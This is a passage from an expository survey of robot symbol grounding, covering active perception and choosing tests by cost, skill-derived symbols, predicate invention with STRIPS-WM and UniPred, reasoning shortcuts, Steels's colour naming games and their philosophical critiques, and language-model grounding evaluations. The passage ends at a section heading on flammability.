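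The recordings came from two earlier projects. In one, a robot performed 11 actions, ten times each, on 36 lidded containers that differed only in colour, weight and contents. In the other, a robot performed eight actions, five times each, on 32 household objects. Thomason, Sinapov and colleagues collected the 81 ordinary words for those objects by having people play "I Spy" with the robot (*Learning Multi-Modal Grounded Linguistic Semantics by Playing "I Spy"*, 2016). For each trial, Amiri and colleagues took sensor readings from these recordings for an object that the recognisers had not trained on.

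On the containers, they compared the decision model with random actions and with a fixed sequence that repeated any action that failed.

| Method | Two words: average cost | Two words: correct | Three words: average cost | Three words: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 17.6 s | 24.5% | 10.1 s | 13.0% |
| Fixed sequence | 37.1 s | 58.3% | 37.1 s | 37.3% |
| Decision model | 29.9 s | 86.0% | 33.9 s | 90.3% |

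Random actions did about as well as guessing. The decision model was faster and much more accurate than the fixed sequence of look, press, grasp, lift, lower and drop. But that sequence leaves out shaking, one of the best tests for weight, and a better sequence would probably have reduced the difference somewhat.

The household objects were harder, but the decision model again had the highest success rate. It worked only because it was limited to the words in the question. When Amiri and colleagues added a few irrelevant words to a question about two words, the average reward fell from over 150 to under 25.

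In one trial, the robot had to decide whether a red and blue bottle of water was yellow and whether it was metallic. After looking at the bottle, it put the probability of "not yellow" at 69 percent and of "not metallic" at 60 percent. Then it pushed the bottle, recording the sound and the forces in its joints. The push raised "not metallic" to 82 percent but "not yellow" only to 73 percent. A push carries no information about colour, but the software still returned an answer for "yellow", based on how few yellow objects it had seen in training. That answer had little effect because the system took measured error rates into account.

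### Learning on the job, and on another arm

A robot in a new home starts without thousands of recorded shakes to learn from. In *Planning Multimodal Exploratory Actions for Online Robot Attribute Learning*, Zhang, Sinapov and Zhang (2021) let the robot learn how reliable its actions were while it answered questions. They added a bonus for actions whose results were still uncertain and a penalty for those it had already tried often. Pressing a soft object gave the result "soft" half the time early in training and 80 percent of the time later. Early on, the robot took 55.5 seconds to answer whether a Coke can was soft, and got it wrong. When asked again later, it looked, pressed and answered correctly in 22.5 seconds.

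They also demonstrated the method on a real arm, which had to say whether a pill bottle half full of beans was empty. After looking, grasping and lifting, the robot put the probability of "empty" at 80 percent. Three shakes changed it to 17, 54 and then 6 percent, and the robot correctly reported that the bottle was not empty. But the sensor readings were recordings from a different robot, because the recognisers worked only for that one. The demonstration therefore shows how further tests can correct a misleading result from lifting, but it doesn't show that this arm could detect the beans.

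Tatiya, Francis and Sinapov (2022), in *Transferring Implicit Knowledge of Non-Visual Object Properties Across Heterogeneous Robot Morphologies*, measured how much of this experience can be transferred between robots with different bodies. Two arms, a Baxter and a UR5, each handled 95 containers with various contents and weights. After practising on only one container of each of four weights, the UR5 recognised weights 22 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Software that mapped both robots' readings into a shared set of numbers let the UR5 benefit from the Baxter's experience. This helped most when the UR5 had handled few objects, but even with the better of the mappings tested, its accuracy was on average about 45 percentage points lower than after practising on all 95 containers. Lin and colleagues' formula for weight avoids this problem because it takes the arm's geometry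 as an input, but nobody has a comparable formula for the sound that contents such as pasta make in a container.

### Using common sense to skip tests

Amiri and colleagues' robot had no information about cans beyond its recordings. A language model can supply some of what was missing. In *Chat with the Environment* (2023), a language model chose actions and received the results from the robot's sensors. Lin and colleagues' robot similarly uses a vision-language model to rule out tests that are probably pointless. To find the one empty can among four, it skipped the two sealed cans and weighed the two with straws in them.

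| Task | Measuring in scene order | Choosing what to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the empty can | 4.0 measurements, 397 s | 2.0 measurements, 257 s |
| Find the ripe avocado | 4.0 measurements, 516 s | 2.0 measurements, 300 s |
| Find a heavy, stiff base for a grocery bag | 9.2 measurements, 1,019 s | 5.5 measurements, 573 s |

Each task had only ten trials, but the savings are large, and selective measuring succeeded at least as often. In a simulated version of the can task with four cups, selective measuring succeeded 78 percent of the time. Three vision-language-action models succeeded 0, 4 and 23 percent of the time, while picking a cup at random would succeed 25 percent of the time. The models had not been trained to lift things to compare them, so the result shows only that the habit did not appear without training.

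A robot that skips tests risks never weighing an empty can that looks sealed. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) describes a safer approach for mechanisms with hidden parts. The vision-language model supplies only the starting probabilities, and the robot updates them by touch while allowing for the possibility that the model missed something.

### One choice in numbers

A made-up case shows how cost and reliability combine. A robot must report whether a box is heavy, and it starts at 50 percent. A right answer earns 50 points and a wrong one loses 50. Looking is 65 percent reliable and costs 1 point, while lifting is 95 percent reliable and costs 10. The expected scores are

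$$\text{Look: } 0.65 \times 50 - 0.35 \times 50 - 1 = 14$$

$$\text{Lift: } 0.95 \times 50 - 0.05 \times 50 - 10 = 35$$

Lifting is clearly better, with an expected score of 35. Looking first and then lifting would score 34, because the robot would trust the lift whenever the two disagreed, so the look would only subtract a point. If the robot were already 85 percent sure of the answer, it could report at once and also expect 35 points, so above that level it would do better not to lift.

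Now suppose each lift has a 5 percent chance of breaking something worth 1,000 points. That lowers the expected score for lifting by another 50 points, to minus 15. Looking now scores higher than lifting, and so does a blind guess, which averages 0. Lifting and looking score the same when the chance of breakage is 2.1 percent. An engineer would therefore need to know whether the robot drops 1 percent of boxes or 3 percent, which takes hundreds of lifts to establish.

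Amiri and colleagues' model allows for a failed action but not for a broken object, which they left to future work. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) recommends a gentler test, in which the robot raises the object only a few millimetres to estimate the load before lifting it fully. If this were as reliable as a full lift and cut the chance of breakage to 0.1 percent, the score would recover to 34. Some properties can't be tested gently, because the test itself destroys the object.

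### What a poke costs

A sum like this needs every cost on one scale, but Connell objected that social costs, such as that of a poke, are "not necessarily commensurate with time". A robot can find out whether someone is asleep by poking them, which takes about a second, so a model that counts only time will rank poking above almost anything else. Connell notes that poking is sometimes acceptable with people but unwise with bears, and that lifting is fine for books but not for snakes. The cost of a test can therefore depend on what the object is, which may be what the robot is trying to find out. Connell's robot relies on its owner's advice instead.

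But any choice between tests implies a relative weighting of their drawbacks, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose the owner says, "If Grandfather might be asleep, wait ten minutes before you poke him, but don't wait an hour." This advice implies that avoiding a poke is worth between ten minutes and an hour of the robot's time. Amiri and colleagues' model also contains such a weighting. A short question to a person doesn't take 100 seconds, so the penalty of 100 for asking presumably includes the bother to that person. Since a right answer is worth 1,000 more than a wrong one, the robot should ask only if the reply would raise its chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

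This reply shows that consistent choices imply trade-off rates between outcomes, but not that the owner could state those rates in advance. Connell is right that most people would find it easier to say "don't wake Grandfather" than to give a number of seconds. An engineer can combine the two approaches by removing forbidden actions from the robot's list and letting the decision model choose among the rest. That suits a robot surrounded by people and boxes, because the engineer can ban poking the people while the robot still calculates whether to lift the boxes.

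Spoken advice also fails in situations the owner didn't think of, as with the zebra that Connell's robot would ignore. A robot told never to poke a sleeping person would let Grandfather sleep through a smoke alarm. If the owner adds an exception for alarms, the robot has to judge how likely a fire must be before it wakes him, which depends on how bad it is to wake him for nothing.

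## Symbols a robot derives from its own skills

In the examples so far, a person chose a word, such as "striped" or "heavy", and the robot then needed a test for it. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, instead start with a robot that already has some skills, such as opening a cupboard, and work out which symbols it needs to plan with those skills. They note that designers usually pick a robot's symbols by intuition and introspection, and then have to fit those symbols to a machine whose sensors and limbs are very different from their own.

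### Where a skill can start and where it ends

Here a state is a full set of low-level measurements, such as joint angles and depth readings, rather than a list of predicates. Each skill $o$ has an *initiation set* $I_o$, which contains the states in which the skill can start. If the robot starts the skill somewhere in a set of states $X$, the *image* is the set of states in which it might end up:

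$$\text{Im}(X, o) = \{s' : P(s' \mid s, o) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in X\}$$

$P(s' \mid s, o)$ is the probability that skill $o$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. A symbol is a name for a set of states, along with a test for whether the current state is in that set.

Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed cupboard and can do two things, open the cupboard and take a bottle out of it. With made-up angles, the sets might look like this:

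| Set of states | Door angle | Gripper | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the plan | 0° | Empty | In the cupboard |
| "Open" can start | 0° to 10° | Empty | Anywhere |
| Possible after "open" | 80° to 95° | Empty | In the cupboard |
| "Take" can start | 70° or more | Empty | In the cupboard |

Every starting state lies in the initiation set of "open", and every state that can follow "open" lies in the initiation set of "take", so the two-step plan is certain to work. If the door sometimes swung back to 60 degrees, some of the states that can follow "open" would lie outside the initiation set of "take", and the plan could fail.

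The theorem extends this check to plans of any length. If a planner can represent every skill's initiation set and compute the image of any set of states, it can determine whether a plan is certain to run to the end. It computes the possible states after each skill and checks that they all lie inside the next skill's initiation set. A plan fails the check only if some possible outcome would leave the robot unable to continue, so any other correct method must give the same answers. This is why Konidaris and colleagues call these symbols necessary as well as sufficient. They include the goal by treating it as a final skill that can start only in goal states.

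The theorem takes the skills as given and applies to plans that are certain to work. It also assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next, which is a strong assumption for a robot that can't see inside a closed cupboard.

A skill's image, the set of states it can end in from a given set of starting states, can be arbitrarily hard to compute. But many skills end in much the same way wherever they start, so one symbol for their end states is enough. A skill such as "walk through the door you are facing" has to be split into one skill per door, because each door leads somewhere different. Most skills also change only a few measurements. Opening the cupboard leaves the bottle where it was, so the planner can update the door's position and keep everything else. For skills that sometimes fail, Konidaris and colleagues replace the sets of states with probability distributions.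 If "take" requires the cupboard door to be open at least 70 degrees, and the robot opens it that far in nine out of ten attempts, the plan has a 90 percent chance of reaching a state where "take" can start.

In the example, the symbol that a person might call "cupboard open" means "open far enough for this gripper to reach in". A robot with a slimmer gripper might need the cupboard open only 50 degrees, so its symbol would apply from that angle. Different skills can also require different symbols in the same room. A robot that drives to the middle of a wall needs a symbol for each wall, while one that follows walls until it reaches a corner or a door needs symbols for the corners.

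### A robot that learned about its cupboard

Konidaris and colleagues tried the probabilistic version on Anathema Device, a wheeled robot with two arms and a depth camera. Its room contained a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a switch for a light inside the cupboard. When the light was on, it was too bright for the robot to detect the bottle. Programmers had supplied ten skills, which let the robot drive to the cupboard or cooler, open and close each one, turn the switch on and off, and pick up and put down the bottle.

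The robot carried out 167 skills in all. Before and after each one, it recorded its position, joint angles and a depth image, which software compressed into 30 numbers per state. It also recorded which skills it could start. From this data, the software produced twelve operators and a set of symbols with names such as symbol4 and symbol5. The researchers drew sample states from each symbol and averaged the pictures, which let them see that symbol4 corresponded to a closed cupboard and symbol5 to an open one.

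They then asked for a plan to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, starting with both closed and the light on. A standard planner found one in 5 milliseconds. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside, drove to the cupboard, turned off the light, opened the cupboard door, and then went back for the bottle. This order was necessary because of two constraints that nobody had written down as rules: the robot needed both grippers free to open the cupboard, and the open cupboard door would have blocked the light switch.

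The operators also contained errors. In one, driving to the cupboard had a 4 percent chance of flipping the light switch, because compression had distorted a single recording. The researchers also made the job easier by choosing which skills the robot should practise, putting printed markers on objects so that the skills could locate them, and giving the software a simple memory for things hidden from view. They describe two successful plans, one in each direction, but don't report a success rate.

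The method would need a lot of practice in a larger building, because the robot would have to learn separately about picking up each object in each place. *An Empirical Study of Grounding PPDDL Plans for AI-Driven Robots* (Beraldo, Oddi and Rasconi, 2024) applies the method to a simulated service robot in an office where people can block the doorways. If someone is in the way, the robot's skill for reaching a door includes speaking to them before looking for another route. The preliminary results suggest that a few samples are enough to learn consistent symbols for such situations.

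### STRIPS-WM: predicates from pairs of photographs

Anathema could detect whether each skill could start. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) gives its software less information: an image, the number identifying the action the robot then carried out, and the image that followed. The software has no description of what any action does or which objects are in the scene.

The software learns in three stages. In the first, a neural network compresses each image into a short code. Training favors codes that can be used to predict the next code from the current code and the action, and to infer which action connects two codes. This helps the codes preserve differences that matter for acting. Each distinct code becomes a point on a graph, and each recorded action becomes an arrow between two points.

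In the second stage, a constraint solver gives each point on the graph a row of true-or-false predicates and each action its preconditions and effects, which together must reproduce the recorded arrows. The solver treats the absence of a recorded action at a point as evidence that the action is impossible there, though it can make exceptions. Among models that fit equally well, it chooses the one with the fewest effects and then the fewest preconditions.

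Suppose a cup can be on the left or right of a table. Action 1 moves it right and action 2 moves it left. One predicate is enough. It is true when the cup is on the left and false when it is on the right. Action 1 requires the predicate to be true and makes it false, while action 2 does the opposite. The solver could instead have made the predicate true when the cup is on the right, and the plans would be identical.

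In the third stage, a second network learns to read the predicates from an image. The user can then supply a photograph of the current scene and one of the desired scene, and a search program finds the actions that lead from one to the other.

Ajith and Chamzas tested this method on three kinds of task, with 200 pairs of start and goal images for each plan length. It solved every problem involving stacked blocks or photographs of a real dinner table. On a larger, simulated dinner table with five objects and seven places to put them, it succeeded less often when plans were longer. Four other methods generally did worse as plans grew longer. They included LatPlan, the closest earlier system, which also learns symbolic actions from images, and LSR, which did solve the block problems.

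For the real dinner table, the first stage produced 111 points for only 71 arrangements of the objects, so it had sometimes treated two photographs of the same arrangement as different. In the second stage, the solver gave these duplicates the same predicates, which reduced the number to 71. Planning with the predicates succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 93.5 percent for searching the graph directly.

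These results only concern whether the plans were correct. When a simulated arm carried them out, it sometimes slipped or dropped things. It could recover if the objects landed in an arrangement the software had learned, but not if one came to rest between two of the seven places. The operators also apply only to particular objects and places, so adding a sixth object would require new data.

### UniPred: a language model guesses and the data decide

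A language model can already make rough guesses about what picking up a toy changes. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UniPred, which uses such guesses to narrow the search for predicates.

For each possible predicate, the language model proposes whether each skill makes it true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. A neural network then learns a test for the predicate from unlabelled recordings of demonstrations. Training penalises the network if its test shows the predicate changing when it should stay the same, or failing to change as proposed.

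Suppose the language model proposes a predicate that picking up an object makes false and putting it down makes true. A network can satisfy this by detecting whether the hand is empty. If the model also proposes that pushing a box makes the predicate true, the predicate has to be false just before the push. But if the robot has just put down a toy, the predicate has to be true at that moment. No network can satisfy both requirements, so the training error stays high. UniPred converts the error into a score and sends it back to the language model, which proposes a different pattern of effects.

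UniPred then selects the predicates that are most useful for planning. Some depend on several objects at once, such as "no toys on the table", which must be true before the robot wipes the table. Picking up a toy makes this predicate true only if that toy was the last one, so the skill has no fixed effect on it. UniPred instead computes its value after each step from the predicates for the individual toys.

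Wang and colleagues compared UniPred with IVNTR, which trains its tests the same way but searches for the patterns without a language model. The table shows learning time and success on tasks with more objects than in training.

| Simulated task | UniPred: success | IVNTR: success | UniPred: time | IVNTR: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites taking readings | 95.2% | 94.0% | 20 min | 85 min |
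| Stacking blocks | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68 min | 216 min |
| Choosing tools | 100% | 100% | 196 min | 753 min |

The language model mainly saves time, including in tests with photographs of real tables, where each method learned from 20 demonstrations per task. UniPred produced correct plans for 92 percent of new table-cleaning problems and 98 percent of new problems of retrieving objects from clutter. IVNTR reached 90 and 96 percent when given UniPred's method for selecting predicates. A neural network that imitated the demonstrations without predicates did much worse on the satellite task. Its success fell from 92.4 percent on problems like those in training to 11.6 percent on problems with more objects.

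The language model's guesses were not good enough by themselves. When UniPred used the model's first proposals without revising them, average success on new problems in four simulated tasks fell from 94.2 to 25 percent. Pix2Pred, which relies on a vision-language model both to propose predicates and to judge from images whether they hold, never proposed "hand empty". Even with the right predicates supplied, it solved only 33.3 percent of the new cleaning problems and 18 percent of the retrieval ones. These tests used GPT-4o, an older model, and a newer one would probably narrow the gap.

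On a physical arm, a task scored 1 if it succeeded on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. UniPred averaged 0.777 for cleaning and 0.867 for retrieval, while a person choosing the skills for the same robot averaged 0.872 and 0.950. The robot's perception and movements therefore accounted for most of the points lost in cleaning, and UniPred's choices accounted for somewhat more than half of those lost in retrieval.

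### Symbols without words

An owner can't easily talk to a robot about a symbol named symbol4, so each of these systems needs another way to receive a goal. Konidaris and colleagues worked out from the pictures what each numbered symbol stood for, then wrote Anathema's goals as lists of those symbols. STRIPS-WM receives its goal as a photograph, which can't easily express an instruction such as "put the cup anywhere but the edge". In UniPred, people supply the predicates for goals, and the software invents only the others it needs to reach those goals.

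Some invented predicates look easy to translate. STRIPS-WM used 35 predicates for the dinner table, the same as the number of ways to pair five objects with seven places. Each might therefore mean something like "the cup is in place 4", but the training doesn't require that. One of UniPred's predicates, P_toy_table_0, behaves like "the toy is on the table" in the demonstrations. If no demonstration includes a toy on the floor, the training doesn't determine what the predicate's test will return for one.

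This doesn't matter for planning while the robot stays in familiar situations, but it does once someone gives the predicate an English name and uses it in a safety rule. Whether the symbol means anything to the robot is a separate question.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Even when people choose the symbols' names in advance, a system can get the right answers using the wrong concepts, which is called a reasoning shortcut. For example, the car's red_light symbol also responded to pedestrians.

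A small example shows how easily this happens. Suppose a robot has the rule "Carry a cup slowly if it is hot or full". A neural network has to learn tests for "hot" and "full", but the only feedback is whether the robot should have carried each cup slowly. There are four kinds of cup, and the network reports one of four combinations of "hot" and "full" for each kind. For a cup that is neither, only the report "neither" gives the right answer. For each of the other three kinds, three reports do. That makes

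$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

ways to get every answer right. One is the intended way, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In one of them, the network reports "full" for every cup that needs care and never reports "hot". If the owner later adds "Never hand a hot cup to a child", the robot will hand over the hot cup.

Training on other tasks that use the same words can fix this, but more training on the same task won't, because all 27 ways score perfectly on it.

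| Feedback during training | Ways to get every answer right | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to carry the cup slowly | 27 | 26 |
| Also whether to let it cool, if hot | 4 | 3 |
| Also whether to offer a refill, if not full | 1 | 0 |

The extra task has to separate the concepts. Feedback on whether to use a tray would remove no shortcuts if the rule for trays were also "hot or full". Marconato and colleagues describe software called countrss that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network, so an engineer could use it to compare tasks.

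Labels are more direct, because if people mark which cups are hot and which are full, the network can learn each word separately. But in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of properties, and twenty yes-or-no properties have more than a million combinations. Another method needs only a few labelled examples of each concept and compares new objects with them, which works if the network represents hot cups as similar to one another. On a benchmark of real dashcam images, neither method prevented all the shortcuts.

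Another remedy is to limit the inputs to each test. If "hot" depends only on a thermal sensor and "full" only on the cup's weight, and neither reading contains information about the other property, the example has no shortcuts left. This is a version of what Marconato and colleagues call architectural disentanglement, in which a network processes each object separately. Separating the inputs is harder when the evidence for both words is in the same part of a camera image.

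A network can also learn to reconstruct its input from the concepts it outputs. This discourages it from labeling every risky cup "full", because that label wouldn't indicate whether to reconstruct a steaming cup or a brimming one. But the network could still swap the labels for steaming and brimming cups and reconstruct every cup perfectly.

When shortcuts remain, a method called bears can show which concepts to distrust, though it doesn't remove the shortcuts. It trains several networks and encourages them to reach the right answers in different ways. If one network classifies a cup as hot and another as full, their averaged output is uncertain, so the owner knows which concepts need labels.

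Researchers can let a system learn its own concepts and then name them, as they did with Anathema's symbols. Renaming can correct a network that has only swapped "hot" and "full", but it can't separate the two if one symbol covers both.

Anathema has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". Because there is only one bottle in the room, it can infer this when the cooler is empty and the robot isn't holding anything. Its operator for taking the bottle from the cupboard therefore requires the cooler to be empty. If someone put a second bottle in the cooler, the planner would rule out taking the first one, even if the cupboard were open and the first bottle were in plain view.

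## Colour words agreed between robots, and whether they solve the problem

Anathema formed its symbols only to plan with them, so no other robot had to understand symbol4. Robots that work together need shared words. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Luc Steels (2008) describes a decade of experiments in Brussels and Paris in which artificial agents invented words and came to agree on them. He argues that these experiments solve the problem Harnad posed, and his main example is a game about colours.

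### One round of the game

*A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) describes a version with two small humanoid Nao robots and a set of toy monsters in different colours. One robot is the speaker and the other the hearer. An *agent* here is a stored set of colour categories and words. Each round, the software picks two agents at random from a larger population and loads them into the robots.

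Both robots photograph the scene and compute the average colour of each monster. The speaker then picks one, say the green one. It has no colour categories yet, so it stores the value it measured, (7, 246, 9), as the typical example, or prototype, of a new category. It makes up a word, "fusemo", links it to the category and says it aloud. The hearer doesn't know the word, so the speaker points to the green monster. The hearer links "fusemo" to a category whose prototype is the value its own camera measured, (5, 243, 2). The two robots now share a word, but each links it to its own category and can't inspect the other's.

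In later rounds, the speaker finds which of its categories is closest to the monster it picked and checks that no other monster is closer to that category. If one is, the speaker creates a new category. Otherwise, it says the word it links most strongly with the category. The hearer finds the category it links most strongly with that word and points to the monster that best fits it. The speaker nods if this is right and points to the correct monster if it isn't.

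These rules let a word succeed even when it describes an object badly. If both agents have only a green category and see a yellow monster and a red one, the speaker can call the yellow one "fusemo", because yellow is closer to green than red is. The round will succeed because the hearer will also point to the greener monster.

After each round, both agents adjust their links. In a closely related version, a new link starts with a strength of 0.5. If a hearer's green category has links of 0.5 to both "fusemo" and "bolima", and a round with "fusemo" succeeds, the links become 0.6 and 0.4. That agent will say "fusemo" the next time it names green. A failed round weakens the link the agents used by 0.1. In Nevens and colleagues' version, success also moves the prototype slightly towards the colour the robot has just seen. They report that without such adjustments the agents' categories never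 align and their vocabularies become enormous.

### What the agents converged on

For details of the colour game, Steels refers to *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005). Steels and Belpaeme used simulated agents instead of physical robots, but gave them real measurements of the light reflected by 1,269 coloured chips. In a typical round, two of ten agents saw four chips. Over 10,000 rounds, the agents' success rate rose to about 90 percent, compared with 25 percent for pointing at random.

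Steels and Belpaeme also measured how much the agents' categories differed, with zero meaning identical. The table averages their results for five separate populations.

| How agents got their categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learned alone | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Agents inherited them from successful agents | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Agents learned them while naming colours together | 0.4 | 5.1 |

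Agents that learned alone could tell the colour chips apart almost perfectly, but each divided up the colours in its own way. Naming colours together aligned their categories. Inheritance also aligned them, but it took about 20 generations to adapt to new colours, while learning agents needed only a couple of dozen rounds.

Populations that never met ended up with different colour categories, even though they saw the same chips and had identical colour vision. A newcomer therefore has to learn the local words. A population of five kept communicating well when newcomers replaced old members slowly, but not when one arrived every 20 rounds.

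Jameson objects in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that the model leaves out much of the variation in how people categorise colours. Robots vary too, since two cameras rarely give the same reading. The game should cope with small differences, because each agent builds its prototypes from its own measurements. An engineer who moved Cassie to a new body had to supply new colour codes, but an agent in the game could play more rounds instead.

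### Steels's claim

Steels calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method, such as a classifier working on sensor data, for deciding whether its concept applies to an object. By this definition, robots had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. Shakey, a wheeled robot, could go to the next room and approach "the big pyramid" on command. But its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" would mean, and Steels accepts this part of Searle's criticism.

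He also rejects training on labelled examples, because people choose the examples and take the labels from an existing human language. He considers Roy's work perhaps the most impressive of this kind, but believes that this approach will never solve the problem, because a solution requires machines that produce their own meanings.

Steels argues that the colour game meets this requirement. The agents start with no colour categories and no words. They create a category only when they need it to tell one sample from the others, so the task determines which distinctions matter to them. They invent words for these categories and adjust both until they can communicate. If any of this had failed, they would have succeeded only by chance, but he reports "almost total success".

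His claim is more modest than his title. By "solved", he means that researchers now understand enough to build experiments in which agents organise their own grounded symbols. Elsewhere in the chapter he sets a higher standard, which includes explaining how individuals choose the meanings they find worth expressing. His example is a four-year-old's drawing of a double-decker bus, with the conductor large and in the middle, probably because buying a ticket was an important event for the child. In the colour game, by contrast, the speaker picks a sample at random.

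In *Language and the game of life*, his commentary on the 2005 paper, Harnad grants that the simulations have the right components but objects that "they are put together wrongly". He adds that colour categories are unlike categories in general and that language is more than naming. The last point is hard to dispute, because a robot with words for "horse" and "stripes" still has to combine them to recognise a zebra from a description, which the colour game never requires. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi likewise thinks research is most needed on the step from signs tied to things to relations between symbols. Steels does cite other experiments on grammar and on phrases such as "your left", so his case doesn't rest on colour alone.

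### Who supplied the meanings?

Taddeo and Floridi had already proposed a stricter standard, the *zero semantical commitment condition*, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). Under this condition, a machine may start with sensors, motors and algorithms, but nobody may build meanings into it or load them from outside. They applied the condition to eight proposed solutions and rejected all of them, including Harnad's. If his neural networks learn from labelled examples, a person has supplied the categories. Even without labels, a person has to build in some biases and check that the resulting groups make sense.

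Steels's experiments were not among the eight, but the same condition can be applied to them.

| Part of the colour game | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Words such as "fusemo" | The agents |
| Boundaries between colours | The agents, using samples the experimenters chose |
| Colour as the thing to talk about | The experimenters |
| The goal of drawing attention to an object | The experimenters |
| The order of turns, and the use of pointing and nodding | The experimenters |
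| The measure of success and the rules for adjusting links | The experimenters |

The experiments would probably fail by the standard Taddeo and Floridi applied to CLARION, a system that learns from rewards. They rejected it because its programmer had set its tasks, goals, rewards and punishments, and the colour game has the same problem. Pointing may be a worse problem, because a hearer that responds correctly to pointing already has a sign that works like "that one", and it uses that sign to learn every new word.

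Steels's best reply is that the goal of a game is different from the meaning of a word used in it. The experimenters wanted the agents to direct each other's attention, but they didn't set the boundary between "fusemo" and the next colour. We don't conclude that children's words mean nothing to them just because they didn't choose to be hungry or to have parents who point at things.

Müller gives this reply some support. He argues that a system needs goals before it can use a symbol rightly or wrongly, though goals alone are not enough for meaning. He thinks nobody, including Floridi, can meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition. In Floridi's own proposal, a machine's first meanings are internal states that correspond to its actions. If the machine is trying to achieve something, it has a goal, which the condition seems to forbid. If it isn't, it is no closer to meaning than a sunflower turning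 towards the sun.

So the condition is probably too strict, but Steels's measure of success is still a problem. Müller asks who the agents' success matters to. A wrong answer changes some numbers in an agent's memory, and only the experimenters care about the result.

Successful communication is also weak evidence that two agents mean the same thing. Steels and Belpaeme note that if the brightest object in most scenes is also the only yellow one, a word can keep both meanings for a long time. An agent that means "bright" and another that means "yellow" will communicate successfully until they meet a bright blue object. The red_light symbol that Marconato and colleagues describe had the same fault, because it also covered pedestrians.

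### Several problems with one name

Müller thinks part of the dispute comes from using one name for several problems. He lists five:

1. If thinking is computation over symbols, the symbols must have meaning before the thinking can start.
2. A system with no goals of any kind has to produce meaningful symbols.
3. Someone has to find the settings that make a machine link words to the right types of object.
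4. Someone has to explain how a species could develop meaning.
5. Someone has to build a system with meaning from a computer, sensors and motors.

He suggests that only the fourth and fifth can be solved, and not by philosophers. The colour game looks most like the third, except that the agents find many of the settings themselves.

Müller lists Steels's colour experiments as one of several existing answers to the easy problem, which is to reproduce what meaning does. He grants that they partly model how communication works, but does not say they solve the problem. Another answer on his list comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo, who objects that such machines have no desires and no life to lose. Müller considers the hard problem, which is to explain how meaning arises, untouched. Steels partly agrees, accepting that if meaning depends on the biochemistry of living things, as Searle believes, experiments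 with robots can't settle the question.

Müller had distinguished the easy and hard problems in a newsletter by 2010. He dated the paper's manuscript October 2013, and it appeared in a 2015 journal issue. He wrote it years before ChatGPT, though a copy posted online in 2025 can make it look like a response to large language models.

### Language models

Language models fall short of Steels's requirement of autonomy even more clearly than systems trained on labelled examples, because their words and categories come from human text. But a vision-language model can usually determine from a photograph whether "green" applies to a cup, so it has the kind of method that his definition of a grounded symbol requires. This ability matters more than autonomy to the owner of a home robot, who would gain little from a robot that described the cup with an invented word such as "fusemo".

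Harnad's case against text alone is that a model trained only on text is like a learner with only a dictionary. The best reply is that text contains more than definitions. People have written down which colour values go with which names, so a text-only model would probably identify (7, 246, 9) as green. If a simple program measured the cup and passed on the numbers, the model could answer correctly without having trained on images. Harnad could respond that people with eyes created the link between values and names, and that the model only inherited it. That is true, but it doesn't affect whether the model can use the link to name colours correctly.

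Coelho Mollo and Millière objected that training a model on images connects one list of numbers to another. The objection applies to the colour game as well, since the hearer's prototype, (5, 243, 2), is also a list of numbers. But the game also corrects the hearer, because the speaker shows it the right monster when it points to the wrong one. Image training also corrects a model, but usually only against captions that people wrote. A robot that reaches for a cup can also detect that its gripper is empty. The case for grounding is therefore stronger for training through action than for training on images alone, at least for words that such failures can test.

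In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to measure grounding with text alone. The models read about an imaginary object, a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. They then had to suggest ideas for a story about klubens, describe the inner traits klubens would have if they had emotions, and explain the connection between their warmth and their absorption of light. Thirteen models and model versions answered five times each. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, graded every answer out of 60 on six criteria, including creativity and style, without seeing the models' names.

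| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without instruction training | 10.4 |

Several models could take an unfamiliar word, combine the properties in its description and write something coherent about it. This useful skill resembles using a definition of "zebra". But no kluben was present, so the test couldn't show whether a model would recognise one. Training a small Llama model to follow instructions raised its score by almost 40 points, though that training gave it no contact with anything warm or soft.

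Oka concludes that some models may be gaining the ability to give meaningful and stable answers to the problem. She acknowledges that the study relied on a single AI grader and used only imagined scenarios. She recommends human graders, who would make the scores more trustworthy, although the scores would still be based on essays.

A better test would put several unfamiliar objects on a table, only one of them warm, soft, elastic and dark, and ask a robot to bring the kluben. The robot would need a thermal sensor and a gripper that could measure softness, and it could make mistakes that an essay would not reveal, such as choosing a black rubber ball that had been lying in the sun.

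## "Flammable": a property whose direct test destroys the object

Connell gives "flammable" as an example of a word whose test is irreversible. A robot can lift a box to weigh it and then put it back down. But if it tests whether an envelope is flammable by setting it alight, it could destroy a bill inside that still needs to be paid.

The result would also come too late to be useful, because the robot needed to know whether to keep the envelope away from the stove, and the test would already have burned it. The robot therefore has to judge flammability without lighting the object, and its programmers have to decide what "flammable" means for things that nobody has ever lit.

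### Things nobody has lit

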